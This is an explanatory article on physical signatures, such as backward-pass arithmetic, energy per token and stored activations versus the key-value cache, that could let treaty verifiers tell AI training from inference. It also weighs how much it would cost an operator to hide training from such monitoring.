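# Physical signatures of neural network training and what it costs to hide them

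## What a training step does and what makes a signature hard to fake

A physical signature of neural network training is a measurable effect, such as memory traffic or power draw, that helps to show a chip is being used for training. A neural network acquires its abilities through training, in which a program feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the finished network, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both run on the same chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the owner of a data centre can switch between them by loading different software.

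Suppose a group of countries signs a treaty that caps the size of new training runs but leaves inference alone, so that hospitals and businesses can keep using the models they have. A verifier then has to check that the operator, the party that runs the chips, is complying. The operator may lie, because a secret training run could give it a commercial or military lead. It also has good reasons to refuse the simplest check, an inspector reading its code, because the code and the finished model are among its most closely guarded secrets. Physical signatures of training are attractive because a sensor might detect them without exposing the code or the model.

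Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compared AI training with uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how they are configured and how long they run. Under his plan, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the network in their memory, and inspectors would later check these snapshots against the operator's records of its training runs. The plan is meant to catch an operator that would cheat only if it could still appear compliant. But AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip is training a network or doing something exempt. Until someone finds a reliable method, he wrote, some chips must go without the logging software, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

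Later proposals rely more heavily on the distinction. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies classify their customers' largest jobs as training or inference, using data such as power draw and network traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the idea to rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking an operator's declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones, and counts power meters and similar sensors as one of six layers of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found both on-chip and off-chip monitoring mechanisms in four of them. Their last resort, if monitoring leaves doubt, is to cut power to the whole facility, which is effective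 but also stops permitted work.

Compute accounts alone cannot show whether an operator is hiding a job. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵, because the software repeats some calculations to save memory. This discrepancy is innocent, but a hidden job of 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations would produce the same one.

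### One step of training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying a list of numbers by a large table of numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model takes in text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

A training step starts with a forward pass. The chip runs a batch of training text through the layers in order, and each layer's outputs, called activations, become the next layer's input. The program then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and computes the loss, which measures the error. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over the batch.

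The backward pass computes the gradient, which has one number per weight for how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The chip uses the chain rule to compute these numbers from the last layer back to the first, and at each layer it needs the activations saved from the forward pass. With the backward pass included, a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

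Then comes the optimizer update, which changes the weights. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number the developers choose. A network with a single weight can show the whole cycle. Let the weight be 3, the input 2 and the correct answer 5, and let the loss be the square of the error. The forward pass gives 3 × 2 = 6, so the loss is 1. The backward pass gives a gradient of 2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4. The last factor is the input, which is why the chip had to keep it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls by 0.1 × 4 to 2.6. The next forward pass gives 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.04.

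Developers rarely train large models with the plain rule. Adam, long the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to compute each change to the weight. These averages and the high-precision copies of the weights usually kept with them make up the optimizer state.

A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. The network is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights. Shavit points out that the chip has to rewrite its share after every step, because the next gradient must be computed from the latest values. Its memory therefore always contains current weights from the run.

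Arithmetic and memory traffic limit the speed of a training step. Engineers count arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure its rate in FLOP/s. Memory traffic matters because weights, activations and optimizer state sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor, and must be moved to the arithmetic units before they can be used.

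### What inference does instead

Inference consists of forward passes only and leaves the weights unchanged. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. For each token, every layer computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers that the model uses to relate later tokens to this one. The chip stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip reads the weights and the cache from memory again for each new token. According to Scher and Thiergart, arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode, so a chip draws more power during prefill than during decode.

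Prefill is the part of inference that a verifier could most easily mistake for training. It runs many tokens at once through the same tables of weights, in the same order, as the forward pass of training. A chip in a service that summarises long documents may spend much of its time on prefill, with its arithmetic units about as busy as in a training run. The forward pass therefore does little to distinguish training from prefill, and a verifier has to look for differences in the backward pass, the update, or what the chip must store and send to carry them out.

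### A model and a chip for the arithmetic

The size of these differences depends on the model and the hardware, so the figures here use a fixed example to keep them comparable. The model has the published shape of Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each token passes between layers as a list of 8,192 numbers. It has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so each layer stores a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of the same size for every token.

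The model's shape determines how many weights it has. In each layer, the attention tables hold about 151 million weights, and the feed-forward block, which expands the list to 28,672 numbers and shrinks it again, holds about 705 million. The 80 layers together hold 68.5 billion. The tables that translate between the model's 128,256 possible tokens and its internal lists add 2.1 billion, for a total of 70.6 billion, or about 70 billion.

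The chip is NVIDIA's H200. It has 141 GB of HBM, moves data between memory and processor at up to 4.8 TB/s, and performs at most about 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in BF16, a two-byte number format. NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half of the weights are zero in a fixed pattern.

At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 GB, which leaves 1 GB on a single H200 for everything else, so even inference in BF16 needs at least two chips in practice. Reading every weight once takes a single chip 29 milliseconds at full bandwidth. For each token, a forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 140 billion FLOP, which takes one chip 0.14 milliseconds at peak speed.

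This model is dense, meaning that every weight takes part in processing every token. Most recent large models with published designs are sparse mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Such a model's total parameters are all the weights it holds in memory, and its active parameters are those used to process one token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones. Arithmetic per token scales with the active count and memory scales with the total, so results for the dense example must be adjusted before they apply to frontier models.

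### Necessary and incidental signatures

Some signatures are necessary because they follow from the computation of gradient-based training itself. The plainest example is a change in the weights, because a run that leaves every weight unchanged has not trained the model.

Other signatures come from habits of software and scheduling. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to keep their chips at a fairly constant level of use around the clock, whereas the load of an inference service varies with demand. Gradient descent doesn't require this pattern, though it is a sensible description of commercial data centres. Operators can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, and a company that processes documents in bulk can keep its inference chips busy all night. Fixed batch sizes are also incidental, as is the name of a training framework in a software log, which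 an operator can easily change.

A signature can be very large and still be incidental. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data centre's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts in an instant because thousands of chips started and stopped together. Adding servers to the job gradually would smooth the start of a run, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to reduce performance only slightly.

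A necessary signature can shrink a great deal without vanishing. Heim and colleagues write that training has to modify weights in memory to perform well, which is a claim about speed. Mathematically, training must change some weights, but how many, how often, and in which memory can vary. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, changes only a small fraction as many weights as full training does. Heim and colleagues also warn that workload signatures will drift as model designs and training algorithms change. Necessary signatures should be more durable, because effects that come from the gradient should drift less than effects that come from current software.

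### Four tests

Necessity does not by itself make a signature useful. Each candidate has to face four questions:

1. Necessity: does gradient-based training require it?
2. Observability: can someone other than the operator record it?
3. Distinctiveness: does permitted work lack it?
4. Suppression cost: what does the operator lose in compute, time, memory or model quality by removing or weakening it?

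Weight changes rate high on necessity but low on observability. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that monitoring them directly was not currently possible, and Scher and Thiergart thought such monitoring might take up to three years to develop, though they weren't clear how it would work. Power draw rates high on observability, since some cloud companies already record it, but low on necessity.

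Who owns the instrument matters as much as how precise it is. The operator controls the hardware that contains an on-chip counter, and Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe unlimited physical access is enough to undermine a chip's protections, although inspectors may find the damage afterwards. The verifier can own a meter outside the chip, but that meter records only the combined effect of everything the chip does. Early results justify taking both kinds of instrument seriously. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used the power draw of a single H200 to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts a similar separation with the chip's own counters, on a dataset that includes 59 disguised workloads.

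Distinctiveness needs its own test because a signal can be essential to training and easy to measure, yet also appear in other workloads. Training requires intense matrix arithmetic, which a power meter easily detects, but prefill requires it too. A verifier who flagged every busy chip as training would therefore flag every large chatbot service.

A regular rhythm in the power draw can suggest training, but other work can produce it too. Training across many chips tends to alternate between computing and exchanging results, which makes the power draw rise and fall at regular intervals. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tried three decision rules on modelled loads, and all five loads that were not training scored as training. One of them, an inference service whose requests arrived in waves 0.9 times a second, scored 1.00 under every rule. Asynchronous training, in which the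 chips do not wait for one another, scored only 0.59 and 0.47 under two of the rules, so training does not always produce a clear rhythm. Because the loads were modelled, these results do not show how often ordinary services would cause false alarms. Other work can also include the optimizer update, the event that made training most recognisable in Gargiulo's recordings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a decoy that performs the update and discards the result.

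One remedy is to compare power readings with those of a known workload. Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are running approved inference, and record the power draw as a baseline. After that, the verifier needs only a power meter to check that the readings stay close to the baseline. Training would then have to differ only from that workload, which is much easier to satisfy than differing from every conceivable kind of inference. However, inspectors would need to look at the code again whenever the operator makes a major change, and they may struggle to be sure that the code they see is the code that runs.

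The two policy reports from 2024 rate the cost of suppression using expert judgement, with no measurements of their own, and their ratings differ.

| What the verifier observes | Heim and colleagues on evasion | Scher and Thiergart on evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in use | Very hard or impossible | Easy for a state, which can split the job |
| Power draw | Possible, at a substantial loss of efficiency | Likely possible, at a medium cost |
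| How busy the chips are | Possible, perhaps at a substantial loss | Likely possible, for example at 20% extra cost |
| Traffic between servers | Possible, perhaps at a substantial loss | Potentially difficult if the verifier caps the bandwidth |
| Changes to weights in memory | Difficult | Unclear |

Much of the disagreement is about who is cheating. Heim and colleagues have in mind a customer of a cloud company, who cannot hide how many chips it rents because the number is on the bill. They suggest that the lost efficiency might deter such a customer on a run costing tens of millions of dollars. Scher and Thiergart assume a government that owns the data centres and can afford a 20% increase in cost. On a $50 million run, that increase is $10 million, which is a serious sum for a start-up but a small one for a defence ministry. A signature that an operator can remove for a fifth of the cost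 of the run may therefore still be worth monitoring when the operator is a company, but a verifier facing a state needs signatures whose removal multiplies the cost of training.

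## The extra arithmetic of the backward pass

The backward pass does about two thirds of the arithmetic in a training run, so it is a good candidate for a signature that is hard to remove. A developer that could skip it would train up to three times as fast, so developers already have a strong commercial reason to shorten it. Looking at a single layer shows why that is difficult.

### Three matrix products per layer

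Let X be a table of numbers with one row per token, and let W be the layer's table of weights. The forward pass multiplies the two:

Y = XW

This product costs 2 FLOP per weight per token.

The backward pass reaches the layer with dY, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. From dY the chip computes two more products, where the raised T means that rows and columns trade places:

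dX = dY Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ dY

The input gradient, dX, becomes the dY of the layer below, so the backward pass can't continue without it. The optimizer uses the weight gradient, dW, to change the weights. Computing each gradient takes as many operations as the forward product.

A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass and 4N for the backward pass, or 6N in all. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reaches the same total by counting the operations for every weight matrix in a transformer. For the 70B example, the forward pass takes 140 billion FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 280 billion, for a total of 420 billion. A run on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the backward pass.

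Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, found that the usual 2:1 ratio of backward to forward arithmetic can vary from 1:1 to 3:1. It falls when the first layer holds most of the weights, because no layer below needs an input gradient. It rises when batches are tiny, because the optimizer's own arithmetic, about 18 FLOP per weight for Adam, is then spread over only a few tokens. Neither case matters much for a large language model. The 70B example spreads its weights over 80 layers, and with a batch of a million tokens, Adam adds 18 FLOP per weight to about 6 million. Epoch AI also checked the ratio with a profiler, a program that records what a chip executes. The profiler miscounted parts of the backward pass, but the corrected figures also pointed to 2:1.

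In a mixture of experts, N is the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 222 billion FLOP per training token, whereas using its total parameter count would give 4 trillion. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that gradient storage and weight updates still grow with the total count. The gap between total and active parameter counts is widening. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion total parameters, 2.4 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, but only 1.3 times as many active ones.

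### The attention term

The 6N count leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, because that part multiplies activations by other activations and uses no weights. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The forward pass multiplies the queries Q by the keys K to get a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into proportions P, and uses P to average the values V. That takes two matrix products, QKᵀ and PV.

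An efficient backward pass through attention takes five matrix products (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*). Four compute gradients, and the fifth recomputes the attention scores, because storing them all would take too much memory. *LazyFlash* (Deng, Fan and Li, 2026) counts four because it excludes the recomputation. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) still uses five, even though it moves attention to a four-bit number format.

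At ordinary text lengths, attention barely changes the ratio of training arithmetic to inference arithmetic. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, and software that skips comparisons with later tokens, attention adds about 11 billion FLOP per token to the forward pass of the 70B example and 27 billion to the backward pass. Training then takes 3.04 times the arithmetic of inference on the same text. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention takes more arithmetic than the weights do, and the ratio rises to about 3.3.

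### What is peculiar to the weight gradient

Half of the extra arithmetic looks like inference. Take one of the feed-forward tables in the 70B example that expand each token's list from 8,192 numbers to 28,672, and a batch of 16,384 tokens:

| Product | Size of the result | What it sums over |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, XW | 16,384 × 28,672 | 8,192 inputs |
| Input gradient, dY Wᵀ | 16,384 × 8,192 | 28,672 outputs |
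| Weight gradient, Xᵀ dY | 8,192 × 28,672 | 16,384 tokens |

The matrix product for the input gradient has the same dimensions as the one for an ordinary forward step through the next table, which shrinks the list back to 8,192 numbers. A monitor that recorded only the sizes of matrix products could not distinguish the two.

The forward pass and the input gradient produce a separate row for each token, but the weight gradient adds up the contributions of all the tokens, so its result has the shape of the weights however many tokens there were. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* lists the dimensions of all three products, and only the weight gradient's result has no batch dimension. In the earlier network with a single weight of 3, the first training example, with input 2, gave a gradient of 4. A second example, with input 1 and correct answer 4, gives a gradient of −2.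 With both examples, the forward pass produces two outputs, 6 and 3, but the weight gradient is a single number, 4 − 2 = 2.

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, documents the same two backward products, with the same dimensions, for its own Trainium chips, so the requirement doesn't come from NVIDIA's software.

Standard language model inference has no close equivalent to the weight-gradient calculation. The attention product PV also sums over tokens, but it still gives one row for each query. Linear attention, used in some newer designs, comes closer. It replaces the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size table, to which the model adds the product of each token's key and value. During prefill, the table therefore accumulates a sum over tokens without growing, although it is typically far smaller than a feed-forward weight table. Some methods for compressing a finished model also sum over tokens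 when they compute XᵀX. A verifier would have to allow for both linear attention and these compression methods.

Operand shapes are harder to observe than to interpret. Software can read them easily, since a matrix multiplication function that NVIDIA documents receives both tables and a flag that marks gradient computations. But the operator controls that software. The nine standard counters that Rahman and Tajdari used in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* report measurements such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed once a second, and none reveals the shape of a table. A power meter outside the chip cannot reveal it either. Profilers give more detail on individual operations, but the paper cites an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for one such method, far too much for a working data centre.

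Even a perfect record of sizes could be ambiguous. If the batch in the example held 8,192 tokens, the forward product and the weight gradient would have identical dimensions. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to know which table holds the weights, or see how the dimensions change when the batch size changes.

### Three times the energy, for the same number of tokens

Measuring energy seems to avoid this problem, because a meter can record it without any knowledge of matrix shapes. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. They say an operator can move that energy around or train less, but cannot make training match inference while still updating the weights.

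Training takes three times as much arithmetic as prefill only when both process the same number of tokens. The extra arithmetic takes more time but does not triple a chip's power draw, because prefill can keep the arithmetic units as busy as training does. At peak speed, one H200 needs 0.42 milliseconds per token to train the 70B example and 0.14 milliseconds per token for prefill. A server that prefills three times as many tokens therefore does as much arithmetic as one that trains.

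Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, supply prices that turn this into energy. They model the energy use of language models from measured costs of individual operations, and for NVIDIA's older A100 chip they use 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP of matrix arithmetic. At that price, and counting nothing but the 2N and 6N, the 70B example gives:

| Job | Tokens | Total FLOP | Energy for arithmetic |
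|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 27 kWh |
| Training | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 82 kWh |
| Prefill | 3 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 82 kWh |

A verifier who knows that the chips processed a billion tokens can distinguish the first job from the second, but the meter reading of 82 kWh is not enough on its own to distinguish the second from the third.

The verifier also has to know which model is running. MiniMax-M3, a mixture of experts from 2026, has about 23 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 138 billion FLOP per token, almost exactly as many as inference with the dense 70B model.

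For decode, the threefold ratio can fail even when the token count is known. Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of HBM traffic on the A100 at about 105 picojoules per byte, so reading the 140 GB of weights for a new token takes 14.7 joules, while its arithmetic takes 0.1 joules. If the server is answering a single user, generating that token uses about 50 times as much energy as the 0.3 joules of arithmetic needed to train on one. A server can share each reading of the weights among many users, but by this estimate it has to generate for about 75 of them at once before decoding a token takes as little energy as training on one. This crossover point is rough because the estimate leaves out idle power, the key-value cache and training's own memory traffic.

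Small batches also waste arithmetic, because the matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill any unused space with zeros. In decode runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needed. A counter of executed operations could therefore record more arithmetic per token for a chatbot handling few requests at once than for training.

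Measurements of inference confirm that there is no standard energy per token to use as a reference:

- In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), an H200 used between 0.61 and 0.84 times the energy per token of an H100, depending on the model and the request.
- *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the energy per token 7.3 times, far less than the 70-fold increase in weights. Two of the more efficient serving programs used 25–40% less energy per token than a basic one.
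- *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.22 joules per output token for Llama 3.3 70B from its parameter count alone. A model with about 3 billion parameters used 4.1 joules per token on an H200 in the *Characterization* tests, which served one short request at a time.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still reached 98.2% accuracy without token counts. Energy was one of its inputs, but without a token count it could reflect only how hard and how long the chips ran. The accuracy is good evidence that the training and inference jobs in their dataset differed in ways the counters could detect, but it does not show that the threefold ratio caused those differences. A busy prefill service might also look more like training than most of the inference they ran.

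### Making the token count reliable

Suppose an operator declares a billion tokens of prefill with the 70B model and the meter shows 82 kWh. The declared work accounts for 27 kWh. The other 55 kWh would be enough to train the same model on 667 million tokens. The operator could most easily explain the gap by claiming that it really processed three billion tokens.

A declaration is therefore useful only if the verifier can check it. One way to do this is re-execution, in which the operator commits in advance to a record of its inputs and outputs, and the verifier reruns a random sample on chips it trusts. The operator cannot produce the right outputs for made-up prompts without doing the forward passes, but it could list the same job several times, so the verifier has to look for duplicates. The verifier can also use the rerun to measure the energy used by the actual model and mix of requests,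 provided the trusted chips are the same type as the operator's and run the same software.

Re-execution has received more attention as a way to check declared training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the training and compares the results, which requires care because different chips can round the same calculation differently. For a task with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5. Checking everything would more than double the computation, but checking a small sample would add much less. The auditor needs access to the model. A cryptographic method that keeps the weights private would take about 40 times as long, by the paper's estimate.

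An operator can still hide some training within small errors in the verifier's energy estimate. Karfakis and colleagues' predictions differed from measured energy by 3.4% on average for inference on a single A100, and by 9.5% on another group's published measurements. If the verifier's estimate is 10% too high for a service that processes three billion tokens, the operator could train on 100 million tokens without exceeding it. Reducing the error would let the verifier use a power trace to rule out smaller training runs.

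### What the operator can save

If the verifier has a good token count, the operator can try to reduce the arithmetic in the backward pass. LazyFlash does this for attention by measuring how much gradient reaches each block of queries and skipping many of the blocks that receive little. When Deng and colleagues used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on long documents, the attention backward pass fell from 1,430 to 507 milliseconds per small batch. The model scored 30.2 on a long-document benchmark, against 29.6 with the full backward pass. Across their experiments, overall training ran up to 1.7 times faster.

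These savings reduce the attention term but not the 4N. They also depend on the kind of training. Fine-tuning often computes the loss on only part of each text, such as the answer to a question, so many blocks receive almost no gradient. Pretraining computes the loss on nearly every token, so there are probably fewer blocks to skip.

The 4N itself is harder to reduce. Deng and colleagues mention meProp, a 2017 method that keeps only the largest entries of dY in each layer. This shrinks both backward products but makes the gradient less exact, and they offer no evidence that it works for pretraining large models. An operator can also save up to 2N by freezing some of the weights, as LoRA does, and not computing their gradients, but the frozen weights are then not updated. Recomputing activations to save memory adds up to 2N.

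An operator that trains all the weights in the usual way must therefore perform nearly all of the backward pass's 4N operations per token. If the verifier can confirm how many tokens the declared service processed, each token of hidden training displaces about three tokens of prefill. If the verifier can't, the operator only has to overstate its traffic, which takes no compute.

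## Stored activations compared with the key-value cache

Training uses a layer's input, X, to compute the weight gradient Xᵀ dY long after the forward pass has finished with X, so the chip has to store X until then or recover it. During inference, the chip can overwrite a layer's output once the next layer has used it, and has to keep only the keys and values.

Training and inference both keep temporary data in memory alongside the weights. If the activations stored in training differed reliably in size or behaviour from the key-value cache used in inference, a verifier could tell training from inference without knowing how many tokens the chips had processed.

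### How activations come and go

Developers usually split a training batch into micro-batches. The chips run a forward and a backward pass on each one and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the 70B example, every layer writes its activations to memory during the forward pass, so memory use climbs from layer 1 to layer 80. The backward pass starts at layer 80, reads that layer's activations, frees the space and moves down to layer 79. Layer 1's activations are therefore stored first and freed last. *ByteScale* (2025), an account of training on more than 12,000 GPUs, describes this order as first-in-last-out. The same rise and fall in memory use repeats for each micro-batch.

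The cycle is fast. When Tao and colleagues profiled an eight-layer mixture-of-experts model on four NVIDIA B300 chips, a micro-batch took 295 milliseconds, including 198 for the backward pass. At that speed, three micro-batches would pass between readings of the once-a-second counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. PyTorch, the most common training framework, can also hide the cycle because it keeps freed memory for reuse, and the chip's driver still reports that memory as occupied.

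Some training schedules flatten the curve further. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, showed that under a common schedule the first of p groups must hold activations for p micro-batches at once to keep its chips busy. With eight groups, the first frees the activations of one micro-batch out of eight and soon refills the space, so its activation memory varies by only about an eighth. The last group holds activations for one micro-batch at a time, so its activation memory goes through the full rise and fall. A verifier who looked only at the first group could easily mistake it for a steady inference server.

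### Size of the activations

Korthikanti and colleagues counted everything that a transformer layer must save for the backward pass. With two-byte numbers, their total for one layer is:

activation bytes per token = width × (34 + 5 × heads × sequence length / width)

The second term covers the attention scores. In the 70B example, which has 64 query heads, it would come to 320 at a sequence length of 8,192, almost ten times the 34. Current software recomputes the scores instead of storing them, and *BitSparse* (2026) accordingly treats attention's peak memory as proportional to the length of the text. That leaves the 34:

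34 × 8,192 × 80 ≈ 22.3 MB per token

The 34 describes a design that developers have since changed. It includes masks for dropout, a technique that randomly zeroes some numbers during training and that recent large models mostly omit. It also assumes a separate key and value for each query head and a feed-forward block with two tables, where the 70B example has shared keys and values and three feed-forward tables. The same kind of count for the 70B example gives 33.5, because the savings in attention nearly cancel the growth of the feed-forward block. The agreement is partly luck, as the mixture of experts that Tao and colleagues profiled shows:

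| Saved per token and layer, in bytes × width | 2022 formula | 70B example | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Feed-forward block or experts | 19 | 23 | 48 |
| Inputs to normalisation steps | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 33.5 | 59 |

In that model, each token passes through four routed experts and a fifth that all tokens share, and the chip has to save the intermediate results of all five. Experts that a token doesn't use add nothing, so activation memory depends on how many experts each token uses and how wide they are, and depends little on the total parameter count.

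### Size and life of the cache

The key-value cache follows a simpler formula:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. For the 70B example in BF16:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

A token therefore takes 68 times as much memory in training as in inference. Most of that gap arises because the 70B model's attention heads share keys and values. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that OPT-13B, an older model with a fifth as many weights, needs 800 KB of cache per token because it stores a separate key and value for every head. If the 70B model did the same, its cache would take 2.6 MB per token and the ratio would fall to 8.5.

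The cache grows by one entry per layer with each token of the answer, and the chip has to reread the whole cache to produce the next token. With 8,192 tokens in the cache, each reading moves 2.7 GB, which takes a single H200 at least 0.56 milliseconds. Nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be, so the software can't predict how much space a request will need. It can release the space when the request ends, or sooner if it has to evict the request to make room for others.

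A verifier can't rely on the amount of stored data to tell training from inference, because a server can hold many more tokens at once than a training micro-batch contains. Training the 70B example on one sequence of 8,192 tokens produces 183 GB of activations, and a server holding 68 conversations of that length has 183 GB of cache. The operator can also reduce the activations by choosing smaller micro-batches. With 1,024 tokens at a time, the activations take 23 GB, although smaller matrix products tend to use the chip less efficiently.

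### Recomputation

The operator can reduce activation memory much further by keeping only the input of each layer. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the chip reruns that layer's forward computation from the saved input and then computes the gradients. It needs a full set of activations for only one layer at a time, which is 2.3 GB for a sequence of 8,192 tokens in the 70B example. The saved inputs take 2 bytes × 8,192 values × 80 layers, or 1.3 MB per token.

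| What the chip keeps for the 70B example | Per token | For 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 22.3 MB | 183 GB |
| The input of each layer | 1.3 MB | 10.7 GB |
| Key-value cache in BF16 | 0.33 MB | 2.7 GB |
| Key-value cache at one byte per number | 0.16 MB | 1.3 GB |

Recomputation adds about one forward pass, which raises arithmetic by a third, from 6N to 8N FLOP per token, or from 420 to 560 billion in the 70B example. *Know What You Need* (2026) gives 33% as an upper limit for the extra computation, but measured increases in time fall on both sides of that figure. Tao and colleagues found that recomputing every layer took 26.5% more time for the same work. It cut activation memory from 40.8 to 14.7 GiB, and their profile of a training step showed the number of layer forward passes doubling from 64 to 128. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 39% increase on a single layer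 of a 22-billion-parameter model. They attributed the excess over a third to their baseline, which overlapped some communication with the backward pass. In *Adacc* (2025), full recomputation took up over 28% of total training time, which is also equivalent to an increase of about 39%.

Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by recomputing selectively. Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed only the part of attention that produces the scores, which at the time took up most of the memory but needed little arithmetic. For a model of GPT-3's size, this saved 70% of activation memory and added 2.7% to the arithmetic. With long texts, attention accounts for much more of the work, so the best choice of what to recompute has changed. *NSP* (2026) reports that recomputing attention now takes far more computation than recomputing most other parts of the model. The developers of the language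 model A.X K1 recomputed the feed-forward layers and one step that expands compressed keys and values. They judged the slowdown from full recomputation, which the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) puts at several tens of percent, to be too high.

These figures overstate what a dishonest operator would lose, because honest developers also recompute activations to fit their models in memory. Tao and colleagues did so for every layer of their 1.2-trillion-parameter model, even with activations stored in an eight-bit format. An operator training a model of that size would use little memory for activations even without trying to hide anything. Recomputation also does not reduce model quality, provided the second forward pass reproduces the first exactly.

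However, full recomputation strengthens another signature by raising training's arithmetic per token from three times that of prefill to four. A verifier who can confirm the token count then has a larger discrepancy to look for.

### Offloading and reversible networks

The chip can send activations to the server's main memory instead of discarding them, then fetch them back for the backward pass. The speed of PCIe, the link between the chip and the rest of the server, limits how much it can send. Tao and colleagues calculated that one layer of their model produced 3.96 GB of activations in 10.3 milliseconds, a rate of 384 GB/s. The link could carry at most 63 GB/s, so it could transfer only about a sixth of the activations in time. They decided that this saved too little memory to justify the extra software.

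Offloading is easier for the dense 70B example on an H200, which has a link of the same generation. At peak arithmetic speed the chip would produce about 157 GB/s of activations, but large runs rarely reach peak speed. At 40% of peak, the rate would fall to 63 GB/s, which is the link's nominal capacity. Sequence length also matters. In *ByteScale*, offloading overlaps completely with computation only for long sequences, because the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length while activations grow linearly.

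Combining offloading with recomputation removes most of the difficulty. *GreedySnake* (2025) describes training systems that keep most of their data on solid-state drives and, of the activations, offload only each layer's input. For the 70B example, that traffic would be about 9 GB/s at peak speed, well within the link's capacity. The operator must still run the extra forward pass, but the activations left in HBM shrink to little more than one layer's worth.

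Reversible networks avoid storing even the layer inputs. In one design from Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, each layer computes a change from the current state and adds it to the previous state:

next state = previous state + change computed from current state

If the previous state is 2 and the current state of 5 produces a change of 4, the next state is 2 + 4 = 6. During the backward pass, the chip has 6 and 5, computes the change of 4 again, and subtracts it from 6 to recover 2. Repeating this recovers every earlier state from the last two, so activation memory no longer grows with depth. On an 80 GB H100, the largest batch that fitted rose from 26 sequences to 257. Gal and colleagues put the extra computation at 30–50%, although larger batches can use the chip more efficiently and offset some of that.

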